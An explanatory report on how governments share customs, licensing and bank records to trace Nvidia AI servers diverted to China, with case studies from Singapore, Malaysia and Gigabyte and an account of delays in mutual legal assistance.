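# Cross-Border Information Sharing for Tracing Diverted AI Chips

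## How AI hardware gets diverted and who holds the records

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training or running AI models. Most buyers receive them inside servers. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022 because hardware that trains commercial models can also be used for military and intelligence work. An illicit trade has grown alongside the lawful one, mostly through diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold item to a place, user or use that its export conditions forbid. For example, a company in Southeast Asia buys servers with its paperwork in order and resells them, and after one or two more sales they are running in a Chinese data centre.

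To trace diverted servers, an investigator has to reconstruct the sales and shipments one by one. Each left records in the country where it happened, with a customs office, a bank, a freight company or a warehouse. No government holds all of these records. What governments share with each other, and how quickly, determines how far the investigator can trace the servers and whether the results come in time to be useful.

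### From the chip designer to the final user

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, to the customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build servers around its chips, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors rarely deal with end customers. They sell to resellers around the world, most of them small firms.

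Suppose a server takes a long route to China. The builder fits Nvidia's chips into it and sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which ships it to a data centre company in Malaysia. If that company is a front, or gets a better offer, it sells the server to a second local firm. The second firm flies it to a transit state, a country that diverted goods pass through between the first exporter and the final user, and from there it goes to China. Each transfer from one holder or country to the next is a hop, and this server has made seven, counting Nvidia's sale of the chips as the first.

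| Stage | Records it leaves | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to server builder | Invoice, chip serial numbers | Nvidia and the builder |
| Builder to distributor to reseller | Purchase orders, invoices, payments, server serial numbers | The companies and their banks |
| Shipment to the first importing country | Export filing, licence or end-use statement where the law requires one, air waybill, import declaration | Customs and licensing agencies at each end, the exporter, the carrier |
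| Delivery to the declared user | Warehouse receipt, inventory or installation log | The warehouse, the data centre, sometimes Nvidia |
| Resale inside that country | Invoice, payment | The two companies and their banks |
| Shipment through a transit state | Export declaration, new air waybill, transit or import declaration | Two customs services and a freight forwarder |
| Arrival with the final user | Import declaration, payment, installation log | Chinese customs, banks and the user |

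American investigators can reach the export filing most easily. An exporter must send the shipment's details to a government database, the Automated Export System, before the goods leave. The Census Bureau, the customs service and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on AI chips, can look them up. But the filing covers only goods that leave the United States, and many AI servers never enter the country. Tom's Hardware, working from Taiwanese trade statistics, put Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at about $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Taiwan's government holds the first official record of a server's journey on that route.

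Serial numbers are harder to obtain. A customs declaration normally describes goods by tariff code, quantity and value, so an officer in Kuala Lumpur may know that forty servers arrived without knowing which forty. The builder can identify the servers but does not know where they are now. BIS does not keep a running list either. Its licence files and export filings show cumulative shipments, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. The exception is data centre operators with a special BIS authorisation, who must keep such logs and report twice a year.

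The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under American scrutiny, shows what comparing two records can reveal. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip in most AI servers) since 2023, according to press reporting quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the sites where the company kept its hardware. Neither number is suspicious alone, but the difference of about 50,000 is a lead. It does not yet prove diversion, because the chips may have been in a warehouse, and Epoch AI's own range for the case starts at zero.

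All of this depends on genuine documents, and people forge them. US prosecutors also allege that one group put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them, on their own, to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. Forgery is presumably harder when the checker can compare papers from both ends of a hop.

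### Why American law follows the server abroad

American rules distinguish three kinds of movement. An export takes an item out of the United States. A re-export sends it from the country that first imported it to another country. An in-country transfer changes its user or its use without crossing a border. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate all three, as the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) restates. When goods only pass through a country in transit to another, licensing still depends on the destination.

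US export controls apply to the item wherever it goes or, as US officials put it, "the law follows the goods". They cover American-made chips and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which is why they can apply to a server from Taiwan. A reseller in Johor who has never visited the United States can therefore break American law by selling a server to another local firm.

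Whether an export needs a licence can depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips go. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. A violation can therefore involve a server that never left Malaysia, and the decisive record may be an entry in a company register. Some advanced chips can also be in China legally. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed some applications for China case by case instead of presuming denial, and the law firm Baker McKenzie lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips. Somebody who finds an H200 in Shenzhen needs to see the licence file before concluding that it was diverted.

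BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller on its own, and the Justice Department can indict one and ask for extradition, but neither has the power to inspect the reseller's records. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" of the planned diversion, a standard that includes a duty to inquire into warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections on foreign soil. There is little prospect of either in China. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, so the Chinese authorities have no offence of their own to investigate.

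### The licensing rule of November 2026

Until 19 November 2026, an exporter could generally ship AI chips to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have changed that, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from BIS, now requires a US licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS chose the five countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

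This provision has a large exclusion for chips going to a company whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in the United States. Those transactions need no licence under the provision, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) specifies that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report them. It also describes a conditional 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments that were already in transit.

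The licence requirement improves tracing at the start of the supply chain. Each application gives Washington a record of the declared user and quantity before the goods move, and this now covers shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia that would not have produced a US export filing. Reports on US-owned data centres should fill some of the remaining gaps. Later transfers are as hard to trace as before, because smugglers will not apply for a licence to resell, and the invoice, payment record and second air waybill remain with whoever held them before.

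The same rule covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. BIS had taken the position since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Now a chip can become subject to a new licence requirement without being moved, because the data centre has taken on a different customer. Detecting this depends on the operator's contracts and usage logs, since shipping records don't show a change of customer.

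The licence requirement does not oblige the five governments to share records with Washington. However, BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system, which gives them a reason to cooperate but may also give them a grievance. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes the Singapore government's response that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, which falls well short of promising to enforce those laws.

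In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked for every shipment of Nvidia chips to be monitored so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). On 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would refuse to apply it to companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as agreement to the American rule. However, the condition Anwar described covers chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the BIS licence requirement covers chips arriving in Malaysia. It is still unclear how much Malaysia will help with the BIS requirement.

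### How much hardware is involved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every total is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's estimate, the most detailed, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the median, smuggled hardware would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

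Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. For the diversion estimate, it started with publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or overstated allegations, then scaled the result up for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of the volume is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the brokers. This gave 700,000. The headline figure combines the two, with more weight on the diversion estimate. It is still closer to the resale estimate because averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median.

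The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud and used a range of 10% to 80%. The estimate also relies heavily on two cases, the Super Micro servers in a US indictment and Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips. Together they make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents counted, and both were allegations when Epoch AI counted them. Excluding both would leave about 30,000 as the starting point for scaling.

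Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not independent confirmation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. One input was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings and implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) describes the data as patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's resale model also draws on the CNAS model, so an error in the CNAS assumptions about vendors would affect all three estimates.

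Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on vendor counts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Lawful trade could explain some of the gap, because importing countries often record where goods originated and exporting countries where they were first sent. A Malaysian-built server sold through Hong Kong could therefore count as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Separating the lawful part of the gap from the rest would require the individual declarations behind the totals, and each customs service has only its own.

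The shipments and purchases that outsiders can document individually add up to a tiny fraction of the billions in the other estimates. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. These figures are almost certainly undercounts, because C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents name explicitly and the university figures cover only six months. But that does not prove that the whole gap between these figures and the larger estimates is smuggling that the documents missed.

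### Sharing, and how quickly it has to happen

Governments can exchange such records on request, spontaneously or automatically. In sharing on request, one agency answers another's question, as when BIS asks Malaysian customs what became of a particular consignment. In spontaneous sharing, an agency volunteers a lead, as when Malaysian customs notices servers leaving for an odd address and tells BIS without being asked. In automatic sharing, an agency routinely sends agreed records, for instance every export declaration for AI servers, every night. Requests demand the least of the country that holds the records, but the asker must already know roughly what to ask and whom. Anyone who had seen only one country's figures would not notice a mismatch like the one between the Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, and so would not ask about it.

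The same air waybill can serve as intelligence, which may guide an investigation, or as evidence, which a court will admit. A customs officer who reads its contents to a foreign colleague over the telephone has given intelligence, which is enough to decide which warehouse to watch. For a trial, prosecutors will usually need an authenticated copy, with permission to use it in court, through a slower formal channel, so the same document may have to be shared twice.

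How quickly an answer is needed depends on what the recipient hopes to stop. The tightest deadline is the next flight, because customs in the first importing country can hold the servers only until take-off. After that, another government has to act. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a scheme in which BIS would demand the return of randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, a window meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This gives an indirect sense of the speed involved. If two days is too short to fetch a chip back from abroad, it is presumably not much longer than smugglers need to send one out, and an answer that takes a week will tend to arrive after the chips have left.

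Installation is a looser deadline, after which the servers are running in China and recovery is no longer realistic. Before then, crated servers can wait for a buyer, a connecting shipment, or space and power in a data centre, and a single seizure can recover the whole lot. This wait probably lasts between days and some weeks, though a precise figure isn't possible. Technical location checks are little help during this period because a chip can answer a signal from a distant server only when it is powered up and on a network, so tracing has to rely on paper records.

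The last deadline comes when the chips lose their value. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. A diverted shipment equal to 1% of one quarter's sales would therefore equal 0.5% of a quarter's sales nine months later and 0.25% after eighteen months. The decline is gradual because the chips still work, and smugglers were still selling Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, in 2024. An answer that takes two years will not deny anyone much computing power, but it can still help convict a smuggler who would otherwise do it again.

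## Where the information stopped in the Singapore and Malaysia cases

Governments rarely publish how long they waited for each other's records, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave dates in November 2026 when it complained about slow American help. Police statements, Malaysian officials and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte supply dates for the neighbouring cases. The tightest deadline was the next flight, and only the seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport met it. The criminal charges in these cases are allegations.

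### The Singapore prosecution

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) reports that 22 people and companies were under investigation. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off. The home affairs minister told reporters on 3 March that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

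Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of the Aperia Group, three related Singapore companies, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus by naming an Aperia company as the end user of the servers they were buying (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Two other Singapore companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026) between May 2024 and February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three suppliers of wrongdoing (The Edge Singapore).

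Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the whole case involves $390 million of transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). If the 917 servers were ordinary eight-GPU machines, they would hold about 7,300 chips, or roughly 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the hardware smuggled into China through 2025. Nobody has shown publicly that these servers went to China.

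The first of the 41 transactions took place about nine months before the first charges. Prosecutors charged Superphi, NJ Global Financial and a man who held office in both on 13 November 2026, more than 20 months after those first charges. The whole sequence lasted about 30 months, or three years counting from the first alleged false statement. Before the raids, each extra month without a tip-off let through roughly 90 more servers, the number Aperia International was allegedly passing on each month. After the raids, the delay mostly affected the prosecution, because the servers had presumably gone. On Epoch AI's growth figures, a shipment from May 2024 would also have been about a tenth as large, as a share of quarterly sales, by November 2026.

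Much of what prosecutors needed was already in Singapore. Aperia International dealt with other Singapore companies, so the invoices and payments should have been there. The Dell entity that received the alleged false statements was a Singapore branch, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). But the supplier had the end-user statement, while the buyers and their banks had the resale papers. Presumably nobody had a routine reason to compare them.

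The police knew much less about what happened after the servers left for Malaysia. The minister said in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", and he could not tell reporters how many servers there were or whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore had asked the United States for documents about the suppliers, and Malaysia for anything that showed where the servers went next. He added that the final form of the charges would depend on the answers.

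By March 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, police, customs service and communications regulator were making their own inquiries, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*. In November 2026, Singapore's ministry still could not name a destination beyond Malaysia, and it reported no answer from the Malaysian authorities.

The charges may reflect what Singapore could prove with its own records, though the police have not said so. In March 2025 the minister spoke of inaccurate declarations to Singapore's agencies about the servers' ultimate destination. The fraud charges that police have announced since then concern statements to suppliers. Prosecutors would probably need a Malaysian record to prove a false destination, but they can use invoices from Singapore to show that Aperia was not the end user.

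Singapore could not prosecute anyone for breaking American export controls, because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. That also complicates formal legal assistance between countries, which often requires the conduct to be a crime in both.

### What American investigators knew about Megaspeed and Super Micro

The Singapore inquiry also covered Megaspeed, the cloud company with the unaccounted-for chips. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives dates for Singapore's requests to Washington. Those dates overlap with two American cases.

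| Date | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Police and customs start investigating several companies, including Megaspeed | |
| 24 June 2025 | Police interview Megaspeed's then chief executive | BIS checks exported hardware at Megaspeed |
| 7 July 2025 | Police and prosecutors ask for help in getting Super Micro to cooperate | |
| From September 2025 | Police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | |
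| February 2026 | Police find insufficient evidence against the former chief executive over the declarations | |
| March 2026 | | The Justice Department announces the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder and two others |
| 12 November 2026 | The ministry reports "limited information or assistance" on Super Micro | |
| 23 November 2026 | | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed |

Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for about four months before it learned, from the BIS check in June, that Washington was interested in the company too. Until then, it could hardly have asked about the American inquiry. Spontaneous sharing would have helped, since with one message BIS could have told the police whom to call. Washington at least knew that Singapore was investigating server sales, because Singapore had announced the raids.

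Singapore then asked for records from the supplier, Super Micro. Police needed to compare what the Singapore companies had declared with documents from the countries where the servers started and ended their journey, but Super Micro had provided limited cooperation. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) suggests that the company has said it did cooperate, though this is thin evidence of its side. The ministry's complaint came 16 months after the July meeting.

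American prosecutors may have had a good reason to say little. They allege that Super Micro's co-founder and two others sent about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). They have not charged Super Micro. A case of that size takes a long time to prepare, so prosecutors were probably already working on it when Singapore asked for help in July 2025. Pressing Super Micro for records on Singapore's behalf could have alerted the suspects. Singapore's digital development minister said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*).

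After the arrests, there was little left to hide from the suspects, but Singapore was still waiting for information eight months later. A pending trial also limits what prosecutors will hand over, so a second, longer period of secrecy may have followed. The Justice Department has not explained the delay, and when Garekar asked about Singapore's complaint, it referred her to its March announcement. The FBI did not reply.

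Singapore reached its finding on Megaspeed's former chief executive about seven months after the July request. Police gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew to be inaccurate, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The Justice Department announced the Super Micro arrests within weeks. Nobody outside the two governments can judge whether Super Micro's records would have changed the finding or supported it, but the police had to decide without them. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people, all outside Singapore, is still open.

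The United States blacklisted Megaspeed over the risk of diversion, which does not require proof in court that a particular server reached China. The next day, Singapore's prime minister promised to continue the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The same intelligence can be enough for an American trade restriction but too little for a Singapore prosecution, so a quick answer that Singapore could use only as intelligence would not have given it everything it needed to prosecute.

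The ministry's public complaint seems to have brought a faster response than the private requests. Within two days, Singapore said that its minister had discussed the case with the US Deputy Secretary of State and that both countries would keep communicating. Neither country disclosed any next steps. Later that month the prime minister said the two countries were setting up a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

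### Thirty servers at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's international airport. They announced the seizure on 28 October and valued it at about 50 million ringgit, or $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025 for American AI chips in transit. The paperwork described them as electronic components.

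AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that the airport's customs director, citing the investigation, would not name the country of origin or the destination. She said only that officers had called in a Malaysian company that facilitated the shipment. The public therefore knows only about the middle of the route. The seller's invoice and the export declaration should be in the country of origin, and records of the buyer's order and payment are probably at the destination. Malaysian customs presumably has the air waybill, which names a sender and a recipient, though smugglers can use front companies for both.

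Customs may have given those names privately to the two governments or to BIS. If it did not, the secrecy left foreign agencies knowing less than the smugglers, who will have noticed within a day or two that their cargo was missing. An agency that relied on the press conference heard about it after 13 days and still did not learn whether its own country was involved.

The false description also limits what automatic sharing could have done. Suppose the country of origin had routinely sent Malaysia its export declarations for AI servers. If the exporter had called the cargo electronic components there too, those declarations would not have included the shipment. If the exporter had declared servers and the description changed on the way, Malaysian customs could have spotted the mismatch before the plane landed. What customs has disclosed does not show which of these happened. The officers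 found the servers by inspecting the cargo.

Malaysian customs officers had already seized 72 similar servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, at the same airport in June. The paperwork listed them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Customs suspects that one syndicate was behind both attempts and links it to at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October shipments alone add up to about 102 million, so either the other cases were small or the actual total is well above 100 million.

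The customs valuations were about 1.65 million ringgit per server for the October shipment and 0.73 million for the June shipment, so the October servers were probably newer or more powerful. Serial numbers would confirm whether they were, and the builder could use them to identify the servers' first buyer, who is the obvious person to question next.

### Malaysia asks who its importers are

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into the country. Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister who made the request, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

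The request is understandable because, although every importer has to file a declaration with Malaysian customs, those declarations may not distinguish a server full of Nvidia's best chips from one without them. Customs can list the companies that import servers and still not know which of them to visit. Malaysia's permit requirement does not fill this gap, since it applies only to chips that leave the country or pass through it.

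Washington may not have a complete list of names to share. For sales before the November licensing rule, it generally received no licence application and, if the servers came straight from Taiwan, no export filing either. Nvidia, the server builders and the distributors have the names for those sales. BIS could ask them and pass on some of what it learned, within the confidentiality rules that American law sets for export filings.

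Taiwan is another place to ask, and perhaps a better one, because its customs service should know which companies shipped servers to Malaysia. But the exporter's documents may name a distributor or freight company in Malaysia instead of the data centre that ordered the servers.

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment. Malaysia publicly asked for the company names it would need to do this about 20 months after the American request. It may have asked privately before then, but a government can't monitor shipments to companies it can't identify, so the American request was probably unworkable for much of that time. The names would give Malaysian inspectors a list of addresses but would not reveal which companies had already resold their servers.

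### The Gigabyte server in Shanghai

On Friday 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Its reporters had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Within three days, Gigabyte had traced the numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the machine as a GB300 NVL72, a whole rack of linked chips. For about a year before the report, nobody outside the trade seems to have noticed that the rack was missing.

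Loan records identified the rack. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes it as security for $14 million of borrowing. Reuters had reported days earlier that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI equipment that a group of connected companies had used to raise money. The documents included serial numbers, presumably because a lender needs to know exactly which machine it can claim if the borrower stops paying. Customs declarations usually omit them. The identifying record was in China, and the information reached the manufacturer through the press.

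There is still a gap between the two ends of the route. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack got to Shanghai, and it did not name the Malaysian customer. If the customer resold the rack, it should have an invoice. Malaysian customs should have an export declaration if anyone filed one, though the description may be as misleading as the one at the airport. EconoTimes also reports that the shipment to Malaysia had an export licence. If that is right, a licensing agency has had the customer's name on file since 2025. The agency was probably Taiwan's, because the United States did not generally require a licence for such a sale at the time.

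Gigabyte said on 30 November that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors or investigators had contacted it. It believed it had sent the same customer more small shipments after the one that ended up in Shanghai, and it promised to stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement. Those later shipments are the clearest consequence of the delay, because Gigabyte could have looked into the customer before sending them if somebody had told it earlier.

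Until then Gigabyte had relied on customers' written assurances that they would not divert servers. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) objects that a seller cannot learn from a pledge where a rack goes after it ships, and that serial numbers often help only after the fact. The objection is fair, because Gigabyte could match the numbers in days, but only after somebody had found them in Shanghai. Governments have no regular way to look there.

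Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Reuters had earlier used records from the trade data company ImportGenius to show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. Investigators can therefore get some shipping records from a commercial database without waiting for a foreign government, although these records do not identify the Malaysian buyer.

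### The missing records and the delays

When no answer has been made public, the delay in the table is counted up to the latest official statement on the case. Some answers may have been given privately.

| Case | Missing record | Holder | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore prosecution, resale of 917 servers | End-user statements to compare with resale invoices and payments | Dell, Super Micro and Asus had the statements; Aperia International, its buyers and their banks had the rest | About 9 months from the first transaction to the first charge, and 30 months to the charges of November 2026 |
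| Singapore prosecution, route after Malaysia | Malaysian sales records and export declarations | Malaysian companies and customs | No disclosed answer after 20 months |
| Megaspeed, American interest in the company | Notice of the BIS inquiry | BIS | About 4 months after Singapore began investigating |
| Megaspeed, supplier's documents | Sales and shipping records | Super Micro, and perhaps the Justice Department and the FBI | "Limited" help after 16 months |
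| Kuala Lumpur airport seizure | Identity of the seller and the final buyer | Customs services and companies in two unnamed Asian countries | 13 days to the announcement, with both countries still undisclosed |
| Malaysia's list of importers | Names of companies that receive Nvidia chips | Nvidia, server builders and distributors; BIS for recent licence applications | About 20 months after the United States asked for monitoring |
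| Gigabyte rack, discovery | Serial numbers of equipment in Shanghai | Chinese lenders and the central bank | About a year from shipment to discovery, then 3 days to find the first buyer |
| Gigabyte rack, route from Malaysia to Shanghai | Resale invoice and export declaration | The unnamed Malaysian customer and Malaysian customs | Still missing about a year after the shipment |

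## Mutual legal assistance between prosecutors

Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is formal help between states in obtaining evidence for criminal cases, often under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT). Investigators usually need it to get foreign records that a court will admit or that only a court order can obtain. Singapore's 16-month wait for help with Super Micro's documents was long, but formal requests often take many months and some take years.

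### One request from start to finish

Suppose American prosecutors have an invoice showing that a Singapore company resold a batch of restricted servers, and they want the company's bank records to find out who paid. They draft a request with the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs (OIA). OIA is the American central authority, the office that sends and receives the country's mutual legal assistance (MLA) requests.

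The draft has to describe the suspected crime, the evidence so far and the connection between the crime and the account. The prosecutors therefore need to know a good deal before asking, and can't request everything Singapore has on AI servers. European governments have refused American requests that they saw as "fishing expeditions", according to a seminar report quoted in Statewatch's *EU-USA*, and they have also refused requests over concerns about data protection and the death penalty.

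The request goes to Singapore's central authority, a team of ten in the Attorney-General's Chambers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes how the team works in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). The team's procedures allow two weeks for a response when the request gives no deadline, and it can handle urgent requests outside office hours. It gives priority to cases with a court date, a politically exposed person or assets that may disappear, which could arguably include a server about to leave the country.

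A lawyer then checks for dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Bank records usually also require a production order, which a court can issue only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a particular person committed or benefited from a foreign offence, and to believe that the records are likely to be of "substantial value" to the case. FATF's assessors objected to that phrase because an investigator can hardly know how valuable a document is before reading it. Singapore told them that it interprets the phrase as "relevant", but neither the statute nor the team's procedures define it.

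If the court agrees, the bank produces the records and the central authority sends them to OIA in a form that an American court can admit. Treaties commonly restrict the use of such evidence to the case named in the request, so the prosecutors might need Singapore's consent before BIS could use the records to blacklist the buyer.

Much of the delay comes from back-and-forth questions during the legal review. Singapore's lawyers may ask which account the request means, how it relates to the crime, or whether the conduct would be an offence in Singapore. Some other FATF members complained that Singapore asks too many of these questions, although their feedback was positive overall. Singapore has put templates online to help foreign prosecutors answer more of these questions correctly in their first draft.

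A request from Singapore for Super Micro's sales records would go the other way, to the United States. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) describes how such requests are handled. DOJ's Office of International Affairs (OIA) checks the request against the treaty and American law, then decides who should carry it out. Since 2009, OIA's lawyers have been able to apply to a court in Washington for evidence held anywhere in the country. Before that, they had to pass such requests to federal prosecutors in the district that held the evidence, and those prosecutors tended to put their own cases first.

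OIA's staff told the auditors that even experienced foreign partners often have to supply more information before a request meets American legal standards. The strictest standard is probable cause, which applies to the content of emails. Requests for invoices and shipping records don't normally have to meet it, so a request for Super Micro's records should have been easier to grant than most.

The American investigation of Super Micro's co-founder may better explain the delay. States can generally refuse or postpone help that would interfere with a case of their own. Singapore formally refuses few requests, and FATF lists ongoing domestic proceedings among the usual reasons when it does.

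### How long answers take

The best-known figure for how long mutual legal assistance takes comes from a December 2013 report by the US President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. According to the digital rights group Access Now, the report put the average at ten months for foreign requests for online data held in the United States, with some taking years. A British envoy's summary published by the Cabinet Office gave a similar figure of up to nine months for information to come back from the United States, partly because officials were still sending paper documents across the Atlantic by courier.

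The Review Group recommended more resources for OIA (quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Congress funded a dedicated MLA unit at the FBI in the 2015 financial year. Before then, the FBI took 12 to 18 months on average to return results to OIA. Between December 2016 and May 2020, it took about four months.

That is a large improvement, but the four months cover only the FBI's part of the work. OIA's own review and its questions to the foreign prosecutor take additional time. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also counted each item, such as one interview or one account, separately, and a request can contain several.

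OIA did not get a permanent budget increase until 2019. Its pending incoming cases fell from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, then generally rose. OIA considered 120 to 150 cases manageable for one lawyer, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams handling foreign requests had more than 150. Over roughly the previous two and a half years, the office had hired 80 people and lost 79.

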